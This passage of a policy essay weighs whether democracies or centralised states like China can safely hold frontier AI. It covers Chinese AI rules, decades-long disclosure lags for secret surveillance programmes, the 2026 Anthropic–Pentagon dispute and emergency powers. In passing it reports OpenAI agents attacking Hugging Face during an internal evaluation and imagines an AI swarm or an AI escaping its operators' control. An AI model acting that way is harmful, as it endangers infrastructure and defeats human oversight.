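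Rivals can also reach agreements when neither is far ahead. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI rivals could reach similar understandings, because the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to accept inspections. The treaty is a precedent, but one case cannot show that parity is better for negotiation than a lead.

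### Limits on power and the democratic label

Both of these arguments treat governments as largely alike. Another argument is that limits on power make some governments safer than others. A judge can block an order, a legislature can refuse to pay for a programme, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections help keep such limits in place, but a country can have some of them without fair elections, and an elected government can escape many of them.

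None of these writers develops the argument in full, but several rely on parts of it. According to Kumari, Altman names two major risks from AI, loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company. Amodei has a similar concern about governments, fearing a drone army that a handful of people could run. The need for human enforcers, which Anthropic describes, does not depend on elections and has limited even closed autocracies.

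Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a new limit on government power for a time when machines do most of the work. Each citizen would receive a unique key to a share of compute, which only that person could activate or lease to others. They reason that a government can stop handing out money, so citizens also need something they can withhold, as workers can now withhold their labour. But a government that can seize the data centre might be able to bypass the keys, so this limit would depend on courts or on hardware that officials could not override.

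In V-Dem's 2025 scores, the six countries in the earlier table rank in the same order on the liberal part of the index, which measures limits of this kind, as they do on the whole index. The democratic label is less informative about these limits in the middle of the ranking. Britain and the United States are both electoral democracies, but Britain scores well above the United States on the liberal part. Singapore roughly matches the United States there, despite having much weaker elections.

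Limits on power could replace regime type as the test of whether a government can safely hold frontier AI only if those limits would last without competitive elections. That is doubtful, because a ruler who cannot be voted out has more time and freedom to replace independent judges. The limits would also have to apply to AI itself, including systems that intelligence agencies use in secret.

Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that imperfect checks are better than none. This is true, and it is consistent with the argument that limits on a government are what protect people. Anyone who accepts that argument should, on these scores, prefer the American government to the Chinese one, but should withdraw that preference if the limits disappear, even if elections continue.

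But the two governments compared in that reply have equal power, whereas a democratic lead is meant to give the democracy much more. A weakly checked government with an overwhelming advantage could do more damage than an unchecked one that its rivals can resist. This matters most to people in other countries, who cannot vote in American elections and have little protection from American courts. For them, other states' ability to resist may be the most important limit on American power. Preserving that limit, though, means leaving some authoritarian governments strong enough to resist, and their own citizens would suffer for it.

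### What the critics want instead

Tegmark would let every country develop "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, subject to national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then harmonize them and press the rest of the world to follow. Most people who want to pause AI altogether also have in mind a treaty that would bind China too, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

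Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on deterrence first. Once rivals had grown richer from AI and less hostile to one another, several countries could jointly supervise a slow approach to superintelligence and negotiate how to share the benefits. They are less interested in a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and treat such a project as a variant of the monopoly strategy.

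Amodei and these critics both want coordination with authoritarian governments, but they disagree about how to achieve it. He wants democracies to negotiate from a lead, while the critics think pursuing that lead could cause a disaster before the talks succeed. Shared control would not remove the problem of trust either, because if the United States and China jointly imposed their standards on other countries, most of the world would be subject to two powers it could not vote out.

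## The case for centralised authority, and China's stated position

Tegmark and Hendrycks fear what governments might do in a race for AI, but other writers worry more that governments will be too weak to control it. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies have no institution with enough authority to restrain the most capable systems. Scientists' warnings have little effect, legislators are slow, and people suspect that companies calling for regulation want to keep out competitors. He thinks these societies can at most hope that the companies slow down voluntarily. In China the Communist Party's authority is intact, and he expects the party to use it against any machine that threatens its rule.

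This argument is about who can control AI, though his title sounds like a prediction about who will win the AI race. A government could do one without the other. It could restrain its developers so tightly that it fell behind, or win by letting them take risks. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, did predict in 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", but then softened the remark (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, 2025).

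Events in late 2026 gave that prediction little support. The Chinese developer Zhipu missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Its rival Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it lost access to overseas data centres. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* blamed American companies' defences against distillation and a US rule of 19 November on Chinese firms' use of advanced chips abroad. Beijing can tell a company to use Chinese chips, but one source said the computing capacity available in China could not make up Moonshot's shortfall. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), thought 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic chips can sustain long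 training runs.

A country that is behind in the race might still govern AI better, and that claim deserves a separate hearing.

### Why a centralised state might govern AI better

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell set out a general version of the argument in his 2015 book *The China Model*. He defends political meritocracy, in which a ruling party promotes officials over decades based on exams and their performance in lower posts. He accepts elections for local government but thinks they are a poor way to choose national leaders, because voters are often badly informed and wealthy minorities can block reforms that would cost them money. He also argues that elected politicians have little reason to protect people who cannot vote, including foreigners and future generations. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe, most of its victims would belong to these two groups.

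Writers on "authoritarian environmentalism" apply similar reasoning to climate change. In a 2012 article on Chinese climate policy, the political scientist Bruce Gilley described the model as one in which a few executive agencies make the decisions and the public has little say. Its appeal is that climate policy imposes costs now for benefits decades later, while politicians have to win the next election and the industries that would pay can afford to lobby.

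The argument carries over to AI fairly well. A developer keeps the profit from a dangerous model but bears only a small part of the risk, so someone must be able to impose a loss on it. An elected government that needs economic growth before the next vote may hesitate. A party that appoints the regulators and does not face competitive elections can act at once and keep a restriction in place for twenty years. In one respect AI is an easier case than pollution, because a halt would have to bind a handful of companies with large data centres rather than thousands of factories.

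The Chinese state has shown that it can stop a powerful company quickly. In 2020, regulators blocked the share listing of the financial technology firm Ant Group at the last minute.

It is less clear whether this power leads to good long-term policy. Gilley found that authoritarian environmentalism in China was better at producing policies than at producing results. Sarah Eaton and Genia Kostka, who did fieldwork on Chinese environmental policy between 2010 and 2012, suggested one reason. The party moves local leaders between posts every few years, which encourages them to choose quick, low-quality measures over slow ones that work. Officials may therefore plan only three or four years ahead, even if the party stays in power for decades.

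Authority over AI in China is also less centralised than the theory requires. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the internet regulator, several economic and technology ministries, the foreign ministry, two security ministries and the army among the Chinese bodies involved. In both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those who have it often haven't used it and cannot evaluate frontier models themselves. China's top leaders could overrule all these agencies, but they would first have to learn that a model was dangerous, and past epidemics and industrial disasters give reason to doubt that they would be told quickly.

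### What China says it wants

China's fullest official statement is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, through data centres, open-source software, shared data and help for developing countries. One point is devoted to safety. China proposes timely risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a testing system, sharing information about threats, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. The plan contains no threshold at which a developer would have to stop. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, with respect for national sovereignty.

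China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, it did not win formal approval that year, but 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The organisation is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026). This is in tension with China's support for a UN-led process, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

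The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk while still treating AI as an engine of growth. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" in a speech at the World AI Conference. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech called this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. They were not sure whether he used the term as AI safety researchers do, to mean a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

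China's statements about its talks with the United States repeat these themes. The two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. By late September their officials had held a first discussion as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

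China is much less willing to accept limits on its own access to the technology. After Amodei called in September 2026 for a global slowdown together with continued chip controls, a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking an AI monopoly, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. China would benefit from rules that spread computing power and open-source models, because it has fewer advanced chips than the United States. Its proposals therefore warrant the same caution about self-interest as Anthropic's arguments for tighter chip controls.

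### What Chinese rules require of developers

China has no single AI law. The main rules for language models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, developers of public-facing systems must disclose their practices for risk management, data protection, record keeping, human oversight and content moderation, along with assessments of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity.

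Much of this process concerns a model's output. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Ge Chen, a legal scholar whom Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama cite, concludes that developers must also exclude from training any data the party considers politically sensitive. A February 2024 technical standard for the assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer.

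These content rules protect the party but do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Other rules protect users, such as the regulation on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. It has been in force since July and tightened protection for children. The filing requirements on human oversight and cybersecurity could reduce catastrophic risk, depending on how demanding the regulator is.

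China's work aimed most directly at catastrophic risks is newer. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry released tests called AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter issue from Beijing-based Concordia AI, reports that the tests cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reports that in September the country's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. A national standards committee also issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework that month. Such benchmarks and frameworks can guide developers, but they lack the legal force of the content rules.

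China's filing system still requires a check before a company offers a model to the public, and the United States has no such requirement. An executive order in June 2026 began an American process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, which the Asia Society describes as voluntary and incomplete. China could add tests for biological or cyber risks to its existing check without building a new institution.

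Even then, the check would miss some of the most serious dangers, because the Interim Measures do not apply to models that a company develops and uses internally without offering them to the Chinese public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any public release. A similar accident at a Chinese laboratory could happen before the developer had to file anything under these rules.

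### Power without a reason to use it

A government that can order a halt will do so only if it wants to. Gardels, much like Tegmark, answers that rulers who want to keep power will stop a machine that might take it. This argument is good when leaders believe loss of control is likely, but weaker when they think the risk is small and expect a halt to leave them behind the United States. The desire to keep power also gives them no reason to stop a model that threatens only foreigners.

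An article by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gives some idea of the party's priorities. In Gardels's summary, the threats Chen listed in September 2026 fall under political and ideological security, cybersecurity, espionage and "military struggle". The political threat is that hostile people will use deepfakes and AI-written text to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. The cyber threat comes from American models that find software flaws. A government with these worries has strong reasons to control AI, but many of those reasons also favour building more capable systems of its own.

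The forum post *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* similarly attributes the blocked Ant Group listing to alarm among central authorities after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. On this account, the state acted quickly because Ma had challenged it. The post also describes Chinese regulators as commonly serving political or industry interests, citing failed attempts to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s. If that is right, companies can still influence a centralised state by lobbying, but they lobby officials in private instead of legislators in public.

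Other governments would also struggle to check whether China had kept a promise to stop. Developers disclose to the regulator, and China has no independent courts or free press to expose a false disclosure. Outsiders can test a model once its developer releases the weights, as many Chinese companies do, but they can't learn from this whether a training run has ended as promised. Bessent's stated aims for the new dialogue, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include sharing good practice in testing and a direct line for serious incidents, neither of which would let one country inspect the other's laboratories.

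Giving a state this much power harms its own citizens first. A regulator that can make every developer remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models can also make them remove information about a historical massacre. China already uses this authority to control speech, and its security agencies have used AI for repression in Xinjiang. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama rank China last of the six jurisdictions they compared for policies that protect free expression in AI. Someone who fears extinction above all might accept these harms if the state could reliably slow or stop AI development, but would need good evidence that it could.

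### What would count as evidence

The most persuasive evidence would be a documented case in which a Chinese authority delayed or blocked a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. It would be stronger if the delay cost a leading company money or let an American rival move ahead, since this would show that the government put safety before competition. A binding rule requiring developers to stop at a stated level of biological or cyber capability would also help, though less than a case of officials enforcing it.

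The delays of late 2026 do not meet this test, because the people who described them to reporters blamed American restrictions rather than a Chinese safety order. Wagner and Lindblad also note a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. A developer may stage a release for commercial reasons or out of its own caution, so the GLM-5.3 release would support the case for centralised authority only if officials had required the staging because of a catastrophic risk.

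This reporting has revealed no public case of such an order. Chinese officials may have given one in private, but other governments cannot rely on restraint they never hear about. The American record does not provide an example either, since OpenAI itself decided to pause its work and cancel a release in 2026.

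## Do democratic checks reach secret programmes?

Governments, including democratic ones, often hide their most powerful capabilities, and voters, judges and legislators can act only on what they know. The claim that democracies are safer holders of frontier AI therefore depends partly on whether anyone can hold their governments to account for programmes that most legislators have never heard of. No country has a long public record of using frontier AI in secret, so the nearest evidence comes from intelligence and police agencies.

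### Six programmes and how long they stayed hidden

The table covers five American programmes and one Polish one. The lag is the number of years from a programme's start to the month the public learned what it was.

| Programme | Start | Disclosure and source | Lag (years) | People affected | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO (FBI) | August 1956 | March 1971, activists who burgled an FBI office | 14.6 | Communists, civil rights leaders, Klansmen, anti-war groups; more than 2,000 approved actions | FBI ended it in April 1971; Justice Department guidelines in 1976 |
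| MKUltra (CIA) | April 1953 | June 1975, a presidential commission, after newspaper reports on the CIA | 22.2 | Unknown, because the CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973 | A 1976 executive order required consent for drug experiments |
| SHAMROCK (NSA) | August 1945 | November 1975, Senate investigators, after press reports | 30.3 | Senders of international telegrams; analysts picked out about 150,000 messages a month near the end | NSA ended it in May 1975; new surveillance law in 1978 |
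| Warrantless wiretapping (NSA) | October 2001 | December 2005, officials who spoke to The New York Times | 4.2 | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people in the United States | Congress legalised much of it in 2008 |
| Bulk phone records (NSA) | October 2001 | June 2013, Edward Snowden, through The Guardian | 11.7 | Customers of major American phone companies | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 |
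| Pegasus in Poland | November 2017 | December 2021, Citizen Lab | 4.1 | 578 people | Parliamentary inquiry and prosecutors' investigations after the 2023 election |

COINTELPRO was a campaign to disrupt political groups, partly with forged and anonymous letters. In MKUltra the CIA tested LSD and other drugs, sometimes on people who did not know they were taking them. Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors.

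The median programme stayed hidden for about 13 years. The three that began before 1960 stayed hidden for 15 to 30 years, and the three that began after 2000 for 4 to 12. Some of this improvement may be real, since digital files are easier to copy than paper ones and outside laboratories can now examine a hacked phone. But a programme that began in 2005 and stays secret for 30 years cannot appear in the table until 2035. The table also omits programmes that were never exposed, so the true median is probably longer.

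The timeline of the phone records case also depends on the starting date. The NSA first collected the records on President Bush's orders in 2001, and a secret court took over approving the collection in May 2006. USA Today described a huge NSA database of call records that month, but the public saw no court order until Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one.

Official overseers seldom discovered these programmes. SHAMROCK is the main exception, because Senate staff uncovered much of it themselves. In the other cases, the public relied on burglars, leakers, reporters and a university laboratory. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said that it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that it did, but he could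 not say so in public. The public learned of the collection three months later from Snowden's documents.

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, gives its operator access to a phone's messages, camera and microphone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found traces of it on the phones of Polish opposition figures. Poland's governing party lost power after the 2023 election, and the next government's prosecutor general published a count of 578 targets. In Spain, Citizen Lab found that at least 65 people connected with Catalonia had been targets of spyware. The country's head of intelligence lost her job after acknowledging court-approved surveillance of 18 people.

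Hungary is a less encouraging case. Journalists revealed Pegasus targets there in July 2021, but the same party stayed in office, and the national data protection authority found in 2022 that the cases it had examined were lawful. By then, V-Dem classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy. The European Parliament also investigated spyware, but its recommendations did not bind member states. In Poland, much of the correction came only after an election that the government could lose.

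### How senators and judges see secret work

The Church Committee, named after its chairman, Senator Frank Church, is the usual example of a legislature belatedly holding intelligence agencies to account. The Senate created it in January 1975 by 82 votes to 4, soon after the Watergate scandal, and gave it power to demand documents and testimony. Its staff interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed some 110,000 documents. The committee found abuses under presidents of both parties and published its final report in 1976. The Senate then set up a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

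FISA created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from sitting federal judges. In an ordinary case, the government must show a judge probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent. The judge usually hears only the government's side, although since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers in important cases. The court has no investigators, so it learns about violations mostly from the agencies and the Justice Department.

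Section 702 of FISA gives the judges a more distant role. Congress added it in 2008 to retroactively legalise the post-2001 wiretapping (Mother Jones, *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance*, 2026). Agencies can require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. Once a year, the court approves certifications that set the scope of collection (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). No judge approves the individual targets, who number in the hundreds of thousands each year (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, NPR, 2026). The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this material.

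Americans' messages enter the system when they are exchanged with a foreign target. The FBI can then search the database for an American's name, email address or phone number without a warrant. The FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches, according to an April 2022 surveillance court opinion cited in Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. FBI staff had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The public saw the opinion about a year after the judge wrote it.

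FBI Director Kash Patel now claims that more than 99 per cent of searches comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is strongly critical of the government, cites press reports of an undisclosed court ruling from earlier in 2026. The judges reportedly criticised agencies for using filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, Patel's figure leaves out some of the activity that most needed an audit. Still, judges found the practice and objected to it, and their criticism leaked within months.

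The law also has an expiry date, which forces Congress to return to it. In 2026 the House passed an extension to April 2029 by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. Privacy was only part of the dispute. Locke Step says House Democrats were refusing any extension until the president withdrew his acting intelligence director, while 19 Republicans objected to the lack of a warrant requirement.

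The surveillance continued anyway, because the court had approved new certifications in March and the law lets collection run until they expire on 17 March 2027. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. He and two other senior officials wanted Congress to renew the law before Democrats, who had won control of both chambers, took over in January. In late November, the annual defence bill, which was the bill most likely to include the renewal, was still being negotiated. An expiry date gives legislators bargaining power only over programmes they know about.

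### Exposure without correction in Xinjiang

Chinese police in Xinjiang use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phone checks and home visits, and flags people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch described it in February 2018, about a year and a half after the first procurement notices, and later reverse-engineered a copy of the police app to see what officers recorded. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese documents. According to one of them, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training.

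Outsiders therefore learned about Xinjiang faster than about any programme in the table. They did so because the authorities were detaining people on a scale that relatives abroad noticed and satellites could photograph, rather than because China was open. A wiretap, by contrast, leaves little for an outsider to see.

The two systems differ more clearly in what happened after the exposure. China at first denied running detention camps. In October 2018 Xinjiang's authorities wrote the camps into regional law, and a year later officials said all the "trainees" had graduated. Researchers have since found evidence that the state moved many detainees into ordinary prisons. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. No Chinese court, legislature or newspaper has publicly investigated the programme, and Chinese voters could not remove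 the leaders responsible.

The US Congress also responded to the wiretapping story by legalising much of the practice. But American newspapers could attack that law, companies and citizens could challenge it in court, and senators could later vote to let it lapse.

In these cases, democratic checks did not prevent abuses of secret power and corrected them only in part, years later, usually after someone broke a rule to inform the public. Presidents of both parties kept the programmes going, the intended overseers often knew too little, and some reforms gave legal cover to the practices that had been exposed. A sceptic can fairly conclude that democratic governments readily abuse secret power. But the FBI did end COINTELPRO, the NSA no longer takes copies of every telegram, and Congress stopped the bulk collection of phone records. These corrections are a real advantage over China, though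 a smaller one than the idea of democratic accountability suggests.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over Claude shows what American checks can do when a conflict is public from the start. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

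In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide it without the limits.

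Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes:

- 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert them.
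- 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is a separate procurement law on supply chain risk.

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over the first designation and in Washington over the second.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case, based partly on democracy. Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time if it needed an exception, which a commander might not have time to do. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank supportive of the administration, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it keeps control over lawful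 military uses. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

Parnell's assurance depends heavily on what counts as illegal. Mother Jones points out that the government can lawfully buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. An agency could therefore learn a great deal about many Americans while staying within "all lawful uses".

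Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In her full ruling on 27 August, she found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had violated § 3252. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Two days after writing it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models. Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

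The court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the harm to a single company against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. As quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the test was what Anthropic did, "not why Anthropic does it", so a company with good intentions could still be a supply chain risk.

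The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks that government users requested. The court rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Republican presidents had nominated all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

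The second ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had announced no decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

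*Dispatch from Anthropic v Department of War summary judgment* (2026) reported in July that Congress's next defence bill contained language to stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company under the supply chain law for declining contract terms.

The checks were fairly quick in public disputes. Lin gave her full ruling six months after Trump's order, though by late November the Pentagon still had much of what it wanted. But Anthropic had lawyers, money and a chief executive willing to speak out, and the government had announced its punishment on social media. None of this would help much in checking a secret use of AI.

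Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software, read the military's prompts or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. If the Pentagon had accepted the limits and then broken them in a classified programme, the company might never have known unless someone inside had reported it, as officials and contractors did with the surveillance programmes after 2001.

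### Is a lag of years tolerable?

The shortest lags in the table are about four years. At Moonshot's earlier pace of one major model every six months, a developer would release eight generations in that time. Correction after disclosure can take years more. Congress took another two years to end the bulk collection of phone records, almost 14 years after the collection began. An investigation of a secret AI programme could easily produce rules for systems the agency had stopped using long before.

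How much this matters depends on whether institutions can still act once the harm is discovered. Someone whose messages the FBI searched improperly has been wronged, but a court can later order the agency to stop, and Congress can change the law. The older programmes did serious harm, some of it permanent, but they did not destroy the institutions that eventually exposed them. For example, the Senate was still able to investigate the NSA after the agency had read telegrams for 30 years.

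Frank Church warned on television in 1975 that if a government ever turned the NSA's abilities on the American people, they would have nowhere to hide and no way to fight back. A secret AI system that could search a whole population's communications would come much closer to what he feared, particularly if officials used it to find the leakers and organisers that exposure depends on. A government might then entrench itself before the press reported on the system, and an AI system that escaped its operators' control could do its damage even sooner.

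Late correction is therefore a fair reason to prefer a democratic holder when the danger is slow and reversible, such as improper searches or a growing database. It offers little protection against a quick seizure of power or a serious accident. Even a check that works openly and on a fixed date can be slow compared with the pace of AI. Section 702 has expired, but American agencies can keep collecting messages for about nine months afterwards, which is longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead over China.

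## Do the checks hold in an emergency?

Governments hid programmes such as SHAMROCK from the people who might have stopped them, but in an emergency a government sets legal limits aside openly, often with public support. Emergency powers temporarily let officials do things the law normally forbids, such as detaining people without charge, ruling by decree or taking over private companies. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found explicit emergency provisions in about nine out of ten constitutions.

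Frontier AI could cause an emergency. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face shut down hospitals or power stations, any government would feel pressure to take control of models and data centres. The theft of a model's weights, or intelligence that a rival was about to pull far ahead, might create the same pressure. Governments could also use AI to respond to a crisis with another cause. After a terrorist attack, officials might want to run every phone record and camera feed in the country through a model. A company that refused would probably have fewer defenders than Anthropic had in February 2026 after refusing the Pentagon.

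### Who decides, and who can stop it?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, thought law could not settle these questions. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. No rule can cover every crisis, so somebody has to decide when the rules stop applying, and in his view that person holds the real power. Germany's constitution at the time, for example, let the president suspend basic rights by decree, and the decree that followed the Reichstag fire of February 1933 stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell.

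The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter was more hopeful. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) he argued that democracies sometimes need concentrated power and can survive it if they set the terms beforehand. Above all, the people who will hold the power should not declare the emergency or decide when it ends.

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) draws on Rossiter's account of emergency rule in the Roman Republic. The Senate could ask the two consuls to appoint a dictator, but a consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. Rome named about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none broke the time limit. Sulla and Caesar, each backed by an army, later took the title without accepting the limit.

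In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that judges and legislators should mostly leave emergency decisions to the executive, which has more information and can act faster and in secret. They also doubted that panic leads governments to make especially bad decisions, or that emergency powers accumulate from one crisis to the next.

Their point about speed applies well to AI, since a swarm would keep spreading through computer networks while officials waited for a hearing. Their point about information is weaker. Segal says the companies have most of the knowledge about frontier models, so an official who orders a shutdown may understand the system less well than the people contesting the order.

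### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted governments to be able to act quickly in an emergency but not to keep emergency powers for long. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he thought had caused panic without threatening the state's existence. He argued that an emergency regime should reassure the public and prevent a second attack, then end. The scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet had suggested that officials might openly break the law in a crisis and ask the public to forgive them later. Ackerman feared that officials who treated lawbreaking as a virtue would stir up more panic.

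He proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator", in which each extension of an emergency needs more votes than the last. The table applies it to a legislature of 100 members who all vote.

| Stage | Length | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | 1 week, or 2 if the legislature is not sitting | None | – |
| First extension | 2–3 months | 51 | 50 |
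| Second extension | 2 months | 60 | 41 |
| Third extension | 2 months | 70 | 31 |
| Every later extension | 2 months | 80 | 21 |

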